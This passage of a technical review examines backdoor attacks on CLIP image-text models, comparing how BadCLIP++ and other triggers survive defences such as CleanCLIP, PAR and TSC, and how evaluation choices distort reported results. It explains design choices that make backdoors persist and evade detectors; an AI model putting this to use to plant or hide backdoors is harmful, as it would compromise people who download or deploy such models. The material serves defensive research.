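| CleanerCLIP, ResNet-50 | 500,000 clean pairs | BadNet 0.45% (1.88%), BadCLIP 17.85% (69.87%); accuracy down 6.7 points |
| EftCLIP, ResNet-50 trained on CC3M | Images that contain the trigger, a segmentation model, 100,000 clean pairs | Detects the trigger in 87 to 90% of triggered images |
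| Prompt tuning | Control over how people use the model, so that the prompt stays in place | Encoder weights unchanged, backdoor still present |

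## Do backdoors designed to persist survive clean fine-tuning?

Some backdoors designed to persist do survive clean fine-tuning. BadCLIP++, an attack published in February 2026, still worked on at least 96% of images after each of the four fine-tuning defences its designers tried. In those tests, the attacker controlled the training run and published the weights. The attack was less successful when the attacker could only add poisoned pairs to a dataset, but it still defeated CleanCLIP. The designers ran the defences at a low learning rate and did not test PAR, InverTune or TBAR.

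### Triggered images that sit among real ones

In Bansal and colleagues' small models, photographs with the trigger matched the banana captions but lay far from photographs of real bananas in the embedding space. No clean image lies in that region, so fine-tuning can disturb it without raising the loss on clean data.

Liang and colleagues designed BadCLIP, presented in 2024, to survive clean fine-tuning. They argue that the more the clean pairs conflict with the poisoned ones, the more the model forgets the backdoor. They therefore optimise the trigger so that the model embeds images carrying it close to both captions and photographs of bananas, the target class. Fine-tuning on real bananas then tends to preserve the link between the triggered images and the captions. Planting the backdoor also changes the weights only slightly, which makes it harder to detect.

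BadCLIP++, by Liang and colleagues, draws the triggered images into a tighter cluster, closer to the real images. If the attacker also controls training, it adds penalties that keep the weights near their original values and steer them into a flat region of the loss, where moderate weight changes hardly affect the backdoor.

A test with a linear classifier supports the claim about closeness. The researchers froze each backdoored model's image encoder and trained a classifier on its embeddings of clean ImageNet photographs. The classifier doesn't use captions, so it should label a triggered image "banana" only if the image's embedding resembles those of real bananas. It applied that label to 0.19% of images with the BadNet trigger, 76.00% with BadCLIP and 87.43% with BadCLIP++.

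The evidence on flatness is weaker. The largest curvature of the backdoor loss was 1.60 × 10⁵ for BadCLIP++ and 3.27 × 10⁵ for BadCLIP. Since the loss near a minimum rises with the square of the distance moved, fine-tuning would have to move BadCLIP++ only about 1.4 times as far in the steepest direction (the square root of 3.27/1.60) to raise the backdoor loss by the same amount. This is a modest obstacle for a defender willing to raise the learning rate.

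### Four fine-tuning defences compared

Liang and colleagues planted each backdoor in OpenAI's ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They then ran four defences, each with ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs. CleanerCLIP is the variant of CleanCLIP that adds altered captions, and TSC is a 2025 method based on reordering neurons. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

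| Attack | Before | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 97.00 | 64.52 | 17.13 | 38.77 | 93.89 |
| Blended | 99.62 | 57.85 | 18.43 | 14.05 | 96.52 |
| WaNet | 98.37 | 32.45 | 14.24 | 2.05 | 94.08 |
| SIG | 89.48 | 80.38 | 30.89 | 15.02 | 98.21 |
| BadEncoder | 88.97 | 53.21 | 15.23 | 32.69 | 84.27 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 92.50 | 89.60 | 1.61 | 96.57 |
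| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 96.32 | 99.99 |

Clean accuracy was between 53% and 56% after every defence in the table, so the defences changed the models noticeably. CleanCLIP cut the success rates of the five ordinary attacks to between 14% and 31% but had almost no effect on either version of BadCLIP.

CleanerCLIP nearly removed the older BadCLIP, although Xun and colleagues, who devised CleanerCLIP, had measured a 17.85% success rate for the same attack. BadCLIP is also close to real bananas, so that closeness can't be enough to make a backdoor persist. BadCLIP++ differs from BadCLIP in its captions, trigger and training, and the paper doesn't show which difference defeats CleanerCLIP.

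All four defences used a learning rate of 4.5e-6, less than half of CleanCLIP's usual 1e-5. A higher rate made CleanCLIP much more effective against Singh and colleagues' striped patch, but nobody has reported the same experiment with BadCLIP++. However, 4.5e-6 was already higher than the 1e-6 used to plant the BadCLIP++ backdoor. The defences still failed to remove it, although they weakened ordinary backdoors under the same conditions.

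The comparison also lacks a baseline. The attacker optimises the BadCLIP triggers on a model that has no backdoor yet, so that the model represents them as similar to the target. Untampered CLIP may therefore already classify some triggered images as bananas, but Liang and colleagues don't report how often it does. Part of what survives fine-tuning could be an ordinary weakness of CLIP that no amount of clean training is likely to remove.

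### What TSC does, and whether the comparison tested it

TSC (Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity) comes from Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*. It uses the fact that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If one swaps two neurons together with all their connections, the network computes the same outputs from a different list of weights. TSC works in rounds:

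1. Copy the backdoored model and reorder the copy's neurons so that the two models' activations differ as much as possible, position by position.
2. Join the two models by a curve through weight space, and train the curve on clean data.
3. Take a model from partway along the curve and reorder its neurons to line up with the original again.
4. Train a second curve between the original and this model, and take a point on it as the repaired model.

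With θ_A and θ_B for the two fixed ends, each curve has the form

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\theta_M+t^2\theta_B$$

Training changes only the middle point θ_M. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights of 1 and 5. In the reordered copy they have 5 and 1, so halfway along a straight line between the models both have 3, and neither neuron computes what it did before. As with PAR, clean training then restores what the model needs for ordinary images but doesn't restore the backdoor. The second curve recovers some of the clean accuracy lost on the first.

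Peng and colleagues tested TSC on OpenAI's ResNet-50 after planting a BadEncoder backdoor with "truck" as the target. TSC cut the attack success rate from over 99% to between 0.28% and 1.45% on three zero-shot tasks. Accuracy fell by about four points on STL10 (everyday objects) and six on Food101, and rose by about four on VOC2007. An earlier method, which joins the backdoored model to a fine-tuned version of itself without reordering neurons, left the attack success rate above 99%.

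These results are hard to reconcile with the 84.27% in the table. The target labels and the ways of planting BadEncoder differed, but the amount of training differed far more. Peng and colleagues specify two rounds with two curves each, and 200 passes over about 120,000 captioned images per curve, or about 96 million images counting repeats. The 2026 comparison used one million. Its appendix describes TSC as full retraining followed by a step that keeps predictions consistent across different views of the data, and mentions neither reordered neurons nor curves. In the TSC column, BadNet even survives better than under ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about TSC as Peng and colleagues designed it, and nobody seems to have run that version on BadCLIP++.

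### The theoretical claim and its limits

Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that, near the poisoned weights, a small enough step of clean fine-tuning does not raise the backdoor loss. Let g_bd and g_ft be the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, η the step size, and κ a limit on the curvature of the backdoor loss. One step of clean training then changes the backdoor loss by at most

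$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\eta^2\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the first term is negative, and for a small η it outweighs the second. A flatter region has a smaller κ, so larger steps also leave the backdoor intact. (The abstract calls the result an upper bound on the attack success rate, but the derivation bounds the rise in the loss.)

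The gradients agree because the embeddings of triggered images are close to those of real bananas. Let u be the vector from the average embedding of other images to that of real bananas, and Δ the vector from real bananas to triggered images. Clean training pushes bananas along u, and the backdoor loss falls along u + Δ. If u has length 1 and Δ has length 0.3, the inner product of the two directions is at least 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7, so they can't oppose each other.

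Extending this from embeddings to weights requires several assumptions. If the network responds more strongly to changes in some directions than in others, the triggered images must be even closer to the real ones. The loss must be smooth, and the weights must start in the flat region and stay there after the step. The paper states that its training penalties enforce this last condition in practice, but only the attacker trains with those penalties, so a defender's fine-tuning can move the weights out of the region.

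The two gradients were only slightly aligned for BadCLIP++, with an average cosine of 0.035, or an angle of 88 degrees. The cosine was positive in 75% of batches, although the theorem implies that it should never be negative. The researchers attribute the exceptions mainly to batches with poorly separated minority classes. For the older BadCLIP, the average cosine was about zero and the cosine was positive in only 42% of batches, yet that backdoor also survived CleanCLIP. Clean training evidently doesn't have to reinforce a backdoor for it to persist, as long as the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

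For large steps, the second term of the bound dominates, and the theorem no longer rules out a rise in the backdoor loss. The theorem also does not cover methods that deliberately leave the flat region, as TSC and PAR do. Experiments on ordinary classifiers suggest that such methods can overcome flatness. Peng and colleagues tested TSC against SBL and SAPA, two attacks designed with flat loss regions in mind, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 0.5% of the images poisoned. TSC reduced the success rate of SBL from 97.56% to 7.18%, whereas an improved form of fine-tuning called FT-SAM left it at 89.07%. TSC also reduced the success rate of SAPA from 98.83% to 1.74%, but accuracy fell by six points. However, neither attack was built for CLIP, and neither brings its triggered images close to the target as BadCLIP++ does.

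### Poisoning the data or controlling the training

BadCLIP++ persists almost perfectly only when the attacker controls the training run. Liang and colleagues also tested a version without the training penalties, in which the attacker supplies only the poisoned pairs. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Before | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, standard training | 98.81 | 92.50 | 89.60 |
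| BadCLIP++, standard training | 98.92 | 93.41 | 81.13 |
| BadCLIP++, attacker controls training | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 |

When the attacker doesn't control training, BadCLIP++ withstands CleanCLIP slightly less well than its predecessor, BadCLIP. This is probably because BadCLIP++ disguises its poisoned captions, which makes them harder to filter out but weakens the link to the target. Similarly disguised captions lowered BadCLIP's success rate to 63.22% before CleanCLIP and 23.95% after it. An attacker who can only poison data therefore has to balance persistence against the risk that a filter catches the poisoned pairs.

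The main comparison tests CleanerCLIP and TSC only against the attacker who controls training, so it is unknown how well the data-only version withstands those two methods.

Even an attacker who only poisons data needs a model on which to optimise BadCLIP's trigger. In 2024, Liang and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the model, but noted that BadCLIP also works as data poisoning because it uses standard CLIP training. Singh and colleagues, whose own attacker has no knowledge of the model, consider the need for access a limitation of BadCLIP. OpenAI's CLIP is accessible to attackers because its weights are public, but an attacker who poisons web data for a model that doesn't exist yet would have to optimise the trigger on a substitute.

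Such triggers carry over to other models to some extent. The 2026 paper built its poisoned pairs with the ResNet-50 alone and used them, without the training penalties, to poison other pretrained models. In a test with linear classifiers, BadCLIP++ succeeded on 98.74% of images with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and on 76.92% with UniCL, a model from another developer. OpenAI trained the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/32 on the same 400 million pairs, which may explain the better transfer between them. These rates were measured before any repair, so they don't show whether the backdoor would persist in another model.

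The 99.98% figure is the relevant one for someone who downloads weights from an unknown publisher. If those weights are a modified copy of a public model, getting the original from its developer is safer than fine-tuning. The figures of 81% to 93% are more relevant to a developer who trained on web data, although they also come from briefly poisoning a finished model rather than from training one from scratch.

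### The defences nobody has tried on BadCLIP++

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, BadCLIP++ keeps its attack success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences. Eleven of these only detect suspicious models, images or training pairs. Of the eight that produce a repaired or newly trained model, four left the success rate above 99.90%. Under the other four, it ranged from 98.67% down to 0.37%. The lowest rate was under SAFECLIP, which also removed most of the model's accuracy.

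PAR would move the model well outside the region that the theorem covers, since it rotates the average embedding by more than 90 degrees. That should stop the flatness from protecting the backdoor, but the closeness of triggered images to real banana images might still protect it. If the encoder represents the trigger as a banana-like feature, triggered images could move together with the real banana images and still match banana captions.

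InverTune and TBAR don't rely on clean data to weaken the backdoor. Both removed the older BadCLIP backdoor, but TBAR did so only when the trigger was known, because its detector, DECREE, could not find the trigger. The BadCLIP++ trigger would probably be even harder to find. In tests by Liang and colleagues, DECREE flagged 80% of models with BadNet, 30% with BadCLIP and 10% with BadCLIP++.

Even with a good estimate of the trigger, a repair might damage the model's recognition of real bananas, because the triggered images lie so close to them. Clean accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points even if the model misclassified all 50 banana photographs in ImageNet's validation set, so a defender should also check accuracy on the suspected target class.

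## Is a low attack success rate on ImageNet enough to show that a backdoor is gone?

A low attack success rate on ImageNet shows only that the trigger rarely works in zero-shot classification into 1,000 fixed classes. The same trigger can still work often in other tasks. After cleaning with PAR, which pushes a model's embeddings away from their backdoored positions, the triangle trigger on ViT-B/32 worked on 15.9% of ImageNet images. But when Singh and colleagues had the same model rank captions for COCO photographs, the target was among the top five captions for 91.5% of the triggered images.

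### Caption retrieval after cleaning

The retrieval test used 5,000 samples from COCO's validation set. The model ranks the captions by similarity to a triggered image, and the attack succeeds if the target, usually "banana", appears in the top five. Each cell shows the attack success rate (%) before and after cleaning.

| Model, trigger and method | ImageNet | COCO, top five |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, triangle overlay, PAR | 99.7 / 15.9 | 99.9 / 91.5 |
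| ResNet-50, triangle overlay, PAR | 85.7 / 10.3 | 98.2 / 24.1 |
| ResNet-50, striped patch, PAR | 99.8 / 42.4 | 99.9 / 20.9 |
| SigLIP, text overlay, PAR | 99.4 / 30.9 | 99.5 / 60.4 |
| ViT-L/14, striped patch, CleanCLIP | 100.0 / 84.5 | 22.6 / 6.3 |

An attack succeeds more easily under the top-five rule than under ImageNet's, which counts only first place. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a BadCLIP model on COCO with CleanCLIP, the target came first for 58.90% of triggered queries and was in the top ten for 95.94%. But COCO's captions make the attack harder. Each describes the actual photograph in a full sentence, so it probably outranks the target more often than a bare class name would. That may be why the striped patch on ResNet-50 did worse on COCO than on ImageNet.

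The looser rule explains little of the result for the triangle trigger on ViT-B/32. Singh and colleagues found that, after PAR, a correct caption came first for 43.4% of ordinary photographs and 2.1% of photographs with triangles. If the trigger had only moved a banana caption into fourth or fifth place, these two rates would have been about the same. For the striped overlay, whose backdoor PAR almost removed from the same encoder, the rates were 39.9% without the overlay and 36.6% with it.

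The triangles are also too faint to hide the picture. They are fainter than the noise overlay, and a ResNet-50 cleaned with PAR still ranked a correct caption first for 39.6% of images with that overlay. So the cleaned ViT-B/32 still responds strongly to the triangles.

It is less clear why the same model labels so few of these images as bananas on ImageNet. Perhaps many of them now receive some other wrong label, which the attack success rate doesn't count. Accuracy on triggered ImageNet images would show whether this is the case, but the paper gives only accuracy on clean ones. Tuning PAR on ImageNet wouldn't have revealed the problem, because raising the threshold slightly lowered the attack success rate there while the rate on COCO stayed between 89% and 94%.

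The WaNet warp raises a similar doubt. After PAR on ResNet-50, its attack success rate was 0.0% on ImageNet and 2.3% on COCO, yet it lowered the share of images whose top-ranked caption was correct from 45.3% to 24.7%. The warp may make photographs harder to recognize, or the encoder may still be reacting to it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the same warped images on an unpoisoned model.

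In the last row of the table, the misleading rate is the one on COCO. After CleanCLIP, the trigger still worked on 84.5% of ImageNet images. The attack success rate on COCO was only 6.3%, but it had been only 22.6% before CleanCLIP, so there was little to remove.

### Linear probes and the image encoder alone

A linear probe is the usual way to test CLIP's image encoder without its text encoder. It is a linear classifier trained on the frozen image encoder's embeddings of clean, labelled images.

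In 2023, Bansal and colleagues trained a probe on ImageNet, using the encoder of their small CC3M model with a BadNet backdoor. The attack success rate was 89.81%, even though the probe was trained without captions or triggered images. CleanCLIP reduced it to 3.73%, while accuracy stayed at about 40%. The attack still worked on about 1,860 of the 49,950 test images, compared with roughly 5,200 when the cleaned model classified them with captions.

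The probes that Liang and colleagues trained on OpenAI's ResNet-50 in 2026 gave a very different result. Before any cleaning, BadNet worked on only 0.19% of ImageNet images, and Blended, WaNet and SIG worked on 0.01% or less. A probe result of 0.19% after cleaning would have looked like a near-perfect repair, even though the rate had not changed.

Much of the difference may come from how the models learned their backdoors. Bansal and colleagues' encoder learned the trigger from scratch and discarded most of the content of any photograph that contained it. Their distances correspond to an average cosine of about 0.25 between triggered images and real bananas, and 0.19 between triggered images and their own originals. Both are low, but a linear classifier will still choose "banana" if it fits even slightly better than the other classes. OpenAI's encoder could already recognise thousands of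 things before brief fine-tuning added the trigger. That fine-tuning could have moved triggered images just close enough to the banana captions to change the zero-shot label, while leaving most of the photograph's content available to a probe.

Planting the backdoor after pretraining can't fully explain the low success rate on OpenAI's models, because Liang and colleagues also poisoned three other pretrained image-text models. With linear probes, BadNet worked on 39.91% of images for ALBEF, 51.43% for FLAVA and 31.33% for UniCL, compared with 0.05% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Something about OpenAI's models, perhaps their much larger training set, seems to stop ordinary backdoors from working in ImageNet probes.

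The choice of dataset matters too. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, BadNet had a success rate of 23.39% and WaNet 30.81% with a probe on the same uncleaned ResNet-50. The target appears to be "dog". With only ten classes, some triggered images would be classified as the target by chance, and the paper gives no rate for an untampered encoder, so it's hard to say how much of the success rate comes from the backdoor.

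Larger systems that answer questions about pictures usually take only CLIP's image encoder, and Singh and colleagues write that the backdoor is not effective without the text encoder. That may be true of ordinary triggers in OpenAI's models, but these results show it was not true of Bansal and colleagues' small model or of BadCLIP, which still worked on most images with a probe.

### The same method in different papers

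Three papers report similar attack success rates after applying CleanCLIP to OpenAI's ResNet-50 with a BadNet backdoor: 17% for Bansal and colleagues, 14.5% for Singh and colleagues and 17.13% for Liang and colleagues. The agreement is partly luck, because their training settings differed. Bansal's team used 250,000 clean pairs at a learning rate of 1e-6, Singh's used the same number at 2e-5, and Liang's used 100,000 at 4.5e-6. Clean accuracy was 57% in the first paper and between 53% and 54% in the other two. Two more papers, *InverTune* and the one on CleanerCLIP, used 500,000 pairs and reported BadNet success rates of 4.62% and 1.88% after CleanCLIP.

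For BadCLIP the disagreement is much larger. Liang and colleagues report that the attack still worked on 89.60% of images after CleanCLIP, whereas Singh and colleagues got 40.1%. Singh and colleagues used the poisoned model and trigger that BadCLIP's designers had published, so a difference in the poisoned model can't explain the gap. They attribute it to the fine-tuning settings. They searched over learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes, and settled on five passes in batches of 256 at a learning rate of 2e-5. Clean accuracy was almost the same in both cases, 54.0% and 53.8%, so the lower attack success rate did not come from sacrificing accuracy.

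The 89.6% figure also has less support than its appearance in two papers suggests. Singh and colleagues quote it, with an accuracy of 54.0%, from the 2024 paper on BadCLIP. Liang and colleagues report 89.60% and 53.98% in their 2026 paper. The two pairs of figures are so close that they probably come from the same run.

Singh and colleagues' search shows how easily such gaps can arise. For the striped patch on ResNet-50, their chosen settings left an attack success rate of 62.3%. Doubling the batch size to 512 raised it to 79.3%. Doubling the number of passes lowered it to 33.0%, but also reduced accuracy by more than three points. When results depend this much on the settings, two careful teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same method.

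A well-tuned baseline also makes the gains from newer methods look smaller. On the published BadCLIP model, the attack success rate was 30.4% after PAR and 40.1% after CleanCLIP, a difference of about ten points. Against a baseline of 89.6%, the same PAR result would have looked like an improvement of nearly 60 points. On ViT-B/32, the rates were nearly equal, at 18.2% for PAR and 19.6% for CleanCLIP.

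### Choosing settings without the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this kind of tuning. Researchers can, and picking the best of several runs improves a score even if none of the settings is really better. PAR's rate for the striped patch on ResNet-50 averaged 42.4% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Suppose a researcher tried ten equally good settings and the results varied by this much around the same average. If they followed a normal distribution, the lowest of the ten would on average lie 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

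$$42.4-1.54\times 6.1\approx 33.0$$

Reporting only that run would falsely suggest a nine-point improvement. A defender using the same settings should expect 42.4%.

The settings for the three methods were chosen in different ways. For models cleaned with MSCOCO and SBU pairs, Bansal and colleagues present the settings that gave their "best outcomes". Clean accuracy was about 15% in all of these runs, so they presumably judged outcomes by attack success rate. Those settings included a learning rate fifty times the usual one, which a defender would have had little reason to try.

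Singh and colleagues tuned CleanCLIP, RoCLIP and PAR on a single backdoored model, a ResNet-50 with the striped patch, and then reused those settings for other triggers and for ViT-B/32. This is fairer than tuning on each attack separately, and a defender could do something similar by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and tuning the repair on it. This would still depend on the unknown trigger behaving like the known one. The reused settings worked very well against the noise overlay, which PAR removed completely, but badly against the triangle overlay in COCO retrieval.

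TBAR, a method from Abdelraheem and colleagues, subtracts an estimate of the backdoor, called the trigger vector, from the model's weights. Its one main setting is α, the number that multiplies the trigger vector before it is subtracted. When the researchers treated the trigger as known, they chose α on a validation set. Otherwise, they used a reconstructed trigger and a lower limit on clean accuracy.

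That accuracy limit may have affected the results more than it seems to, because the search ended close to it for both models. For ViT-B/32, the limit was 90% of the starting accuracy, so the model with the Blended backdoor, which started at 61.39%, could not go below 55.25%. It ended at 55.56%. For ViT-L/14, the limit was 98% of the starting accuracy, or 73.26%, and the Blended model ended at 73.68%. A defender who had applied the stricter 98% limit to ViT-B/32 would have had to stop at about 60%, possibly with more of the backdoor left. Defenders cannot tell from the clean data which limit is right.

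### One target label and few models

The choice of target label, usually "banana", can change how two methods compare. With the striped patch on ResNet-50, PAR's attack success rate was lower than CleanCLIP's by 20 points for "banana" (42.4% against 62.3%), 44 points for "strawberry" (28.8% against 72.9%) and only 3 points for "refrigerator" (34.4% against 37.7%). PAR's results for this patch vary by about six points between runs, so the two methods might well be tied on "refrigerator".

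The models are also small. Most published results use ResNet-50 or ViT-B/32, and the largest CLIP model in the main comparisons is ViT-L/14. The test photographs come mostly from ImageNet. Liang and colleagues tested attacks on other kinds of image before cleaning the models, and the Blended trigger worked on 88.88% of sketches, compared with 99.62% of ordinary ImageNet images. They did not repeat those tests on the cleaned models.

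### Triggers in the text

Nearly all removal methods for CLIP are designed for triggers in images, not in text. Besides its attack with optimised captions, *ToxicTextCLIP* tested a simpler one that added a trigger word or sentence to randomly chosen captions. For the simpler attack, the table gives the percentage of triggered searches whose top result was an image of the target class. The models were trained on a million image-caption pairs from either CC3M or YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs.

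| Training data and trigger | No defence | CleanCLIP | SAFECLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, word | 72.13 | 66.65 | 13.63 |
| CC3M, sentence | 64.41 | 56.29 | 20.17 |
| YFCC, word | 50.47 | 29.00 | 12.78 |
| YFCC, sentence | 67.04 | 40.87 | 17.33 |

Without an attack, the rate was 0.38%. On CC3M, CleanCLIP hardly weakened either trigger. By contrast, it largely removed the BadNet patch backdoor from Bansal and colleagues' CC3M model, although that model had trained on more data for longer. The top-ten results are even worse, with the trigger word bringing up the target class within the first ten images 97.55% of the time after CleanCLIP on CC3M.

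CleanCLIP has a self-supervised loss for text, but this may not help against a rare trigger word. A text encoder stores a separate vector for each word or word fragment, and training adjusts that vector only when the word or fragment occurs in a batch, apart from slightly shrinking the weights in general. If the trigger word never occurs in the clean captions, its vector stays almost exactly as the attacker left it. The rest of the encoder changes, but it may still respond to the vector as before. This explanation fits the trigger sentence less well, because that sentence consisted of ordinary words.

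Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Assimilation Matters* that existing defences for finished models, including CleanCLIP, largely overlook text triggers. Their method, AMDET, detects backdoors with text triggers but doesn't remove them. It relies on the fact that a trigger draws the encoder's attention and makes the representations of all the words in the sentence similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, whereas words in an ordinary sentence have distinct representations.

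AMDET can search for a backdoor without knowing the trigger word. It inserts an adjustable vector at the start of many sentences and looks for a value that makes the encoder represent all the words in each sentence similarly, while moving the encoder's output away from both its original output and that of a trusted reference model. If it finds such a vector, the encoder may have a backdoor.

However, the search also succeeds on OpenAI's official CLIP, which nobody is known to have poisoned. The right vector makes that model ignore the rest of the sentence too. Wang and colleagues compare these natural features to universal adversarial perturbations. They distinguish them from planted backdoors by the shape of the loss around the vector, which is a smooth bowl for planted backdoors and irregular for natural features. An attacker who can only type words may not be able to produce such a vector,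 so a natural feature isn't necessarily a usable backdoor.

Across 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders, AMDET found 88.89% of the backdoors, with an average precision of 91.87%. For CLIP encoders whose trigger led to a target text, it found 91.67%, with a precision of 87.30%. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders, the CLIP figures imply that AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean ones. At those rates, if only one downloaded encoder in a hundred had a backdoor, about 14 of every 15 flagged encoders would be clean. AMDET is therefore more useful for deciding which encoders to examine further than for certifying that a repair has worked.

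### What a fuller test would include

Several improvements would need no additional backdoored models:

- **An untampered model as a baseline.** It should go through the same cleaning and see the same triggered images and text. Otherwise nobody can tell a leftover backdoor from the damage that a warp or an overlay does to any model.
- **Accuracy on triggered inputs.** This would reveal triggers that no longer produce "banana" but still make the model wrong.
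- **Retrieval and linear probes, before and after cleaning.** Retrieval results should include first place as well as the top five, and a probe is informative only if the backdoor showed up in it before the repair.
- **A curve instead of a single score.** Plotting clean accuracy against attack success over a range of settings, with several runs for each, would make it harder for a badly tuned baseline to flatter a new method.

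To check the choice of settings separately, researchers could tune every method on one group of triggers and target labels, fix the settings, and then report results only for held-back triggers and labels. The held-back group should include text triggers and altered versions of the original trigger, since an attacker doesn't have to use the exact trigger the model learned.

Testing more labels and models trained from scratch would take more compute. Training a model on CC3M takes 100 GPU-hours, so testing four triggers with three target labels, and running each combination three times, would require 36 models and about 3,600 GPU-hours. Planting the backdoors by fine-tuning takes much less compute, but the linear-probe results suggest that such models may store a backdoor differently from those that learned it from the start.

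## Is the poisoned association erased or only dormant?

A dormant backdoor no longer responds to its original trigger but is still partly present in the model. The most direct evidence of dormant backdoors in CLIP comes from *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024). After Zhu and colleagues cleaned backdoored models with CleanCLIP, four triggers still worked on 26.84% of images on average, and slightly altered versions worked on 80.46%. They conclude that cleaning leaves backdoors dormant instead of eliminating them. Their result fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it for CLIP, because small changes to an image can also fool models that never had a backdoor.

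### Three meanings of "removed"

Someone who says that a backdoor is gone could mean any of these things:

- **The original trigger no longer works.** The attack success rate measures this.
- **No close variant of the trigger works.** A test of this needs a limit on how much a variant may differ from the original. It also needs an untampered model for comparison, since some variants may work on that model too.
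- **The model is internally like one that never had a backdoor.** To test this, one has to compare activations, embeddings or weights.

After cleaning, the original trigger can fail even though much of its effect remains. Suppose an untampered CLIP gives a photograph of a dog a similarity of 0.28 with the dog caption and 0.15 with the banana caption, with or without the trigger. In the backdoored model, the trigger raises the banana similarity by 0.20, to 0.35, so the model labels the photograph "banana". Cleaning reduces that increase to 0.11, just over half its original size. The banana similarity is then 0.26, so the model labels the photograph "dog". A variant of the trigger would have to raise the banana similarity only a little over 0.02 further to restore the "banana" label, compared with 0.13 in the untampered model.

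In Bansal and colleagues' measurements, the Blended trigger still moved image embeddings further after CleanCLIP than it does in a never-poisoned model, which is consistent with some of the poisoned association remaining. A 2026 survey, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, also lists possible residual backdoor behaviour among CleanCLIP's limitations. It argues, without measurements, that the method works on image-text pairs and doesn't directly address shortcuts in the model's representations.

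A model can differ internally from an untampered one and still be safe. PAR, for example, rotates the average embedding by more than 90 degrees, so a model cleaned with it resembles neither the backdoored model nor the original, whether or not the backdoor is gone. Internal differences matter only if they make the trigger, or something like it, work better than it would without them.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

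Zhu and colleagues propose the backdoor existence coefficient to measure how much of a backdoor remains in a model. Its calculation uses three models: the backdoored model, its cleaned version, and one that never had the backdoor.

1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons whose activations change most when an image carries the trigger.
2. Run the same triggered images through all three models and record the activations of the neurons at those positions.
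3. Compare each model's activations with the backdoored model's, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This score is 1 if the two models arrange the images in the same way relative to each other, and lower if the arrangements differ.

Let S with the subscripts D,A be the CKA score between the cleaned and the backdoored model in layer l, and define the other scores in the same way. For a network with N layers, the coefficient is

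$$\rho_{\text{BEC}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

The backdoored model matches itself perfectly, so the first term in the denominator is 1. The formula therefore gives the backdoored model a value of 1 and the never-poisoned model a value of 0. For example, in the first layer of a two-layer network, the cleaned model might score 0.9 and the never-poisoned model 0.5, which gives (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the scores in the second layer are 0.7 and 0.4, that layer's value is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The coefficient is the average of the two layers' values, 0.65.

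Zhu and colleagues computed the coefficient for image classifiers they had cleaned with several methods. It often stayed high even when the original trigger had almost stopped working. It was high after FST, for example, which replaces the classifier's last layer with a newly initialised one and retrains. A new last layer can cut the link to the target label while the earlier layers still respond to the trigger, which could explain the result. The coefficient was lower after SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU, whose objectives resemble that of training on adversarial images.

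A high coefficient is weaker evidence of a leftover backdoor than it seems. The cleaned model started from the backdoored model's weights, so the neuron at a given position probably has a similar function in both. The never-poisoned classifier was trained separately, so its neuron at that position may have an unrelated function. That alone would make the cleaned model look more like the backdoored one. One could check this by computing the same coefficient for neurons that do *not* respond to the trigger. If it were just as high for them, it would reflect the shared starting weights rather than a leftover backdoor.

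CKA is also insensitive to some changes that matter a great deal for a backdoor, because it subtracts the average activation before comparing two models and disregards overall scale. If the trigger pushes every image in the same direction and cleaning removes exactly that push, the CKA score remains 1, as it does if cleaning shrinks all the activations to a tenth of their size. CKA therefore measures how a model arranges triggered images relative to one another, but gives little information about how strongly the trigger pulls them towards the target.

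Zhu and colleagues found that, for most attacks, the coefficient correlated strongly with how often altered triggers worked, and they suggest using it as an indicator of a model's security. But they compared only six cleaning methods, so each correlation is based on about six points, and the coefficient doesn't separate safe models from unsafe ones. Altered triggers worked on 95.97% of images after FT-SAM, which left a relatively low coefficient, and on 96.49% after FST, which left a high one.

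The paper's main text gives no coefficients for CLIP. They would be informative, because when researchers plant a backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning, the never-poisoned, backdoored and cleaned models all descend from the same weights, which mostly removes the ancestry problem. But brief fine-tuning changes a model so little that the scores might be hard to tell apart. If the never-poisoned model scored 0.98 against the backdoored one, the denominator would be 0.02, and an error of 0.01 in the cleaned model's score would shift that layer's result by 0.5.

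### Altered triggers on cleaned CLIP models

For their CLIP experiments, Zhu and colleagues planted backdoors in OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning. They used the same amounts of data and poison as Bansal and colleagues, and the same target label, "banana". Their attacks were BadNet, Blended, SIG and TrojanVQA, the last of which was first designed for models that answer questions about pictures. They then cleaned the models with the contrastive loss alone or with CleanCLIP.

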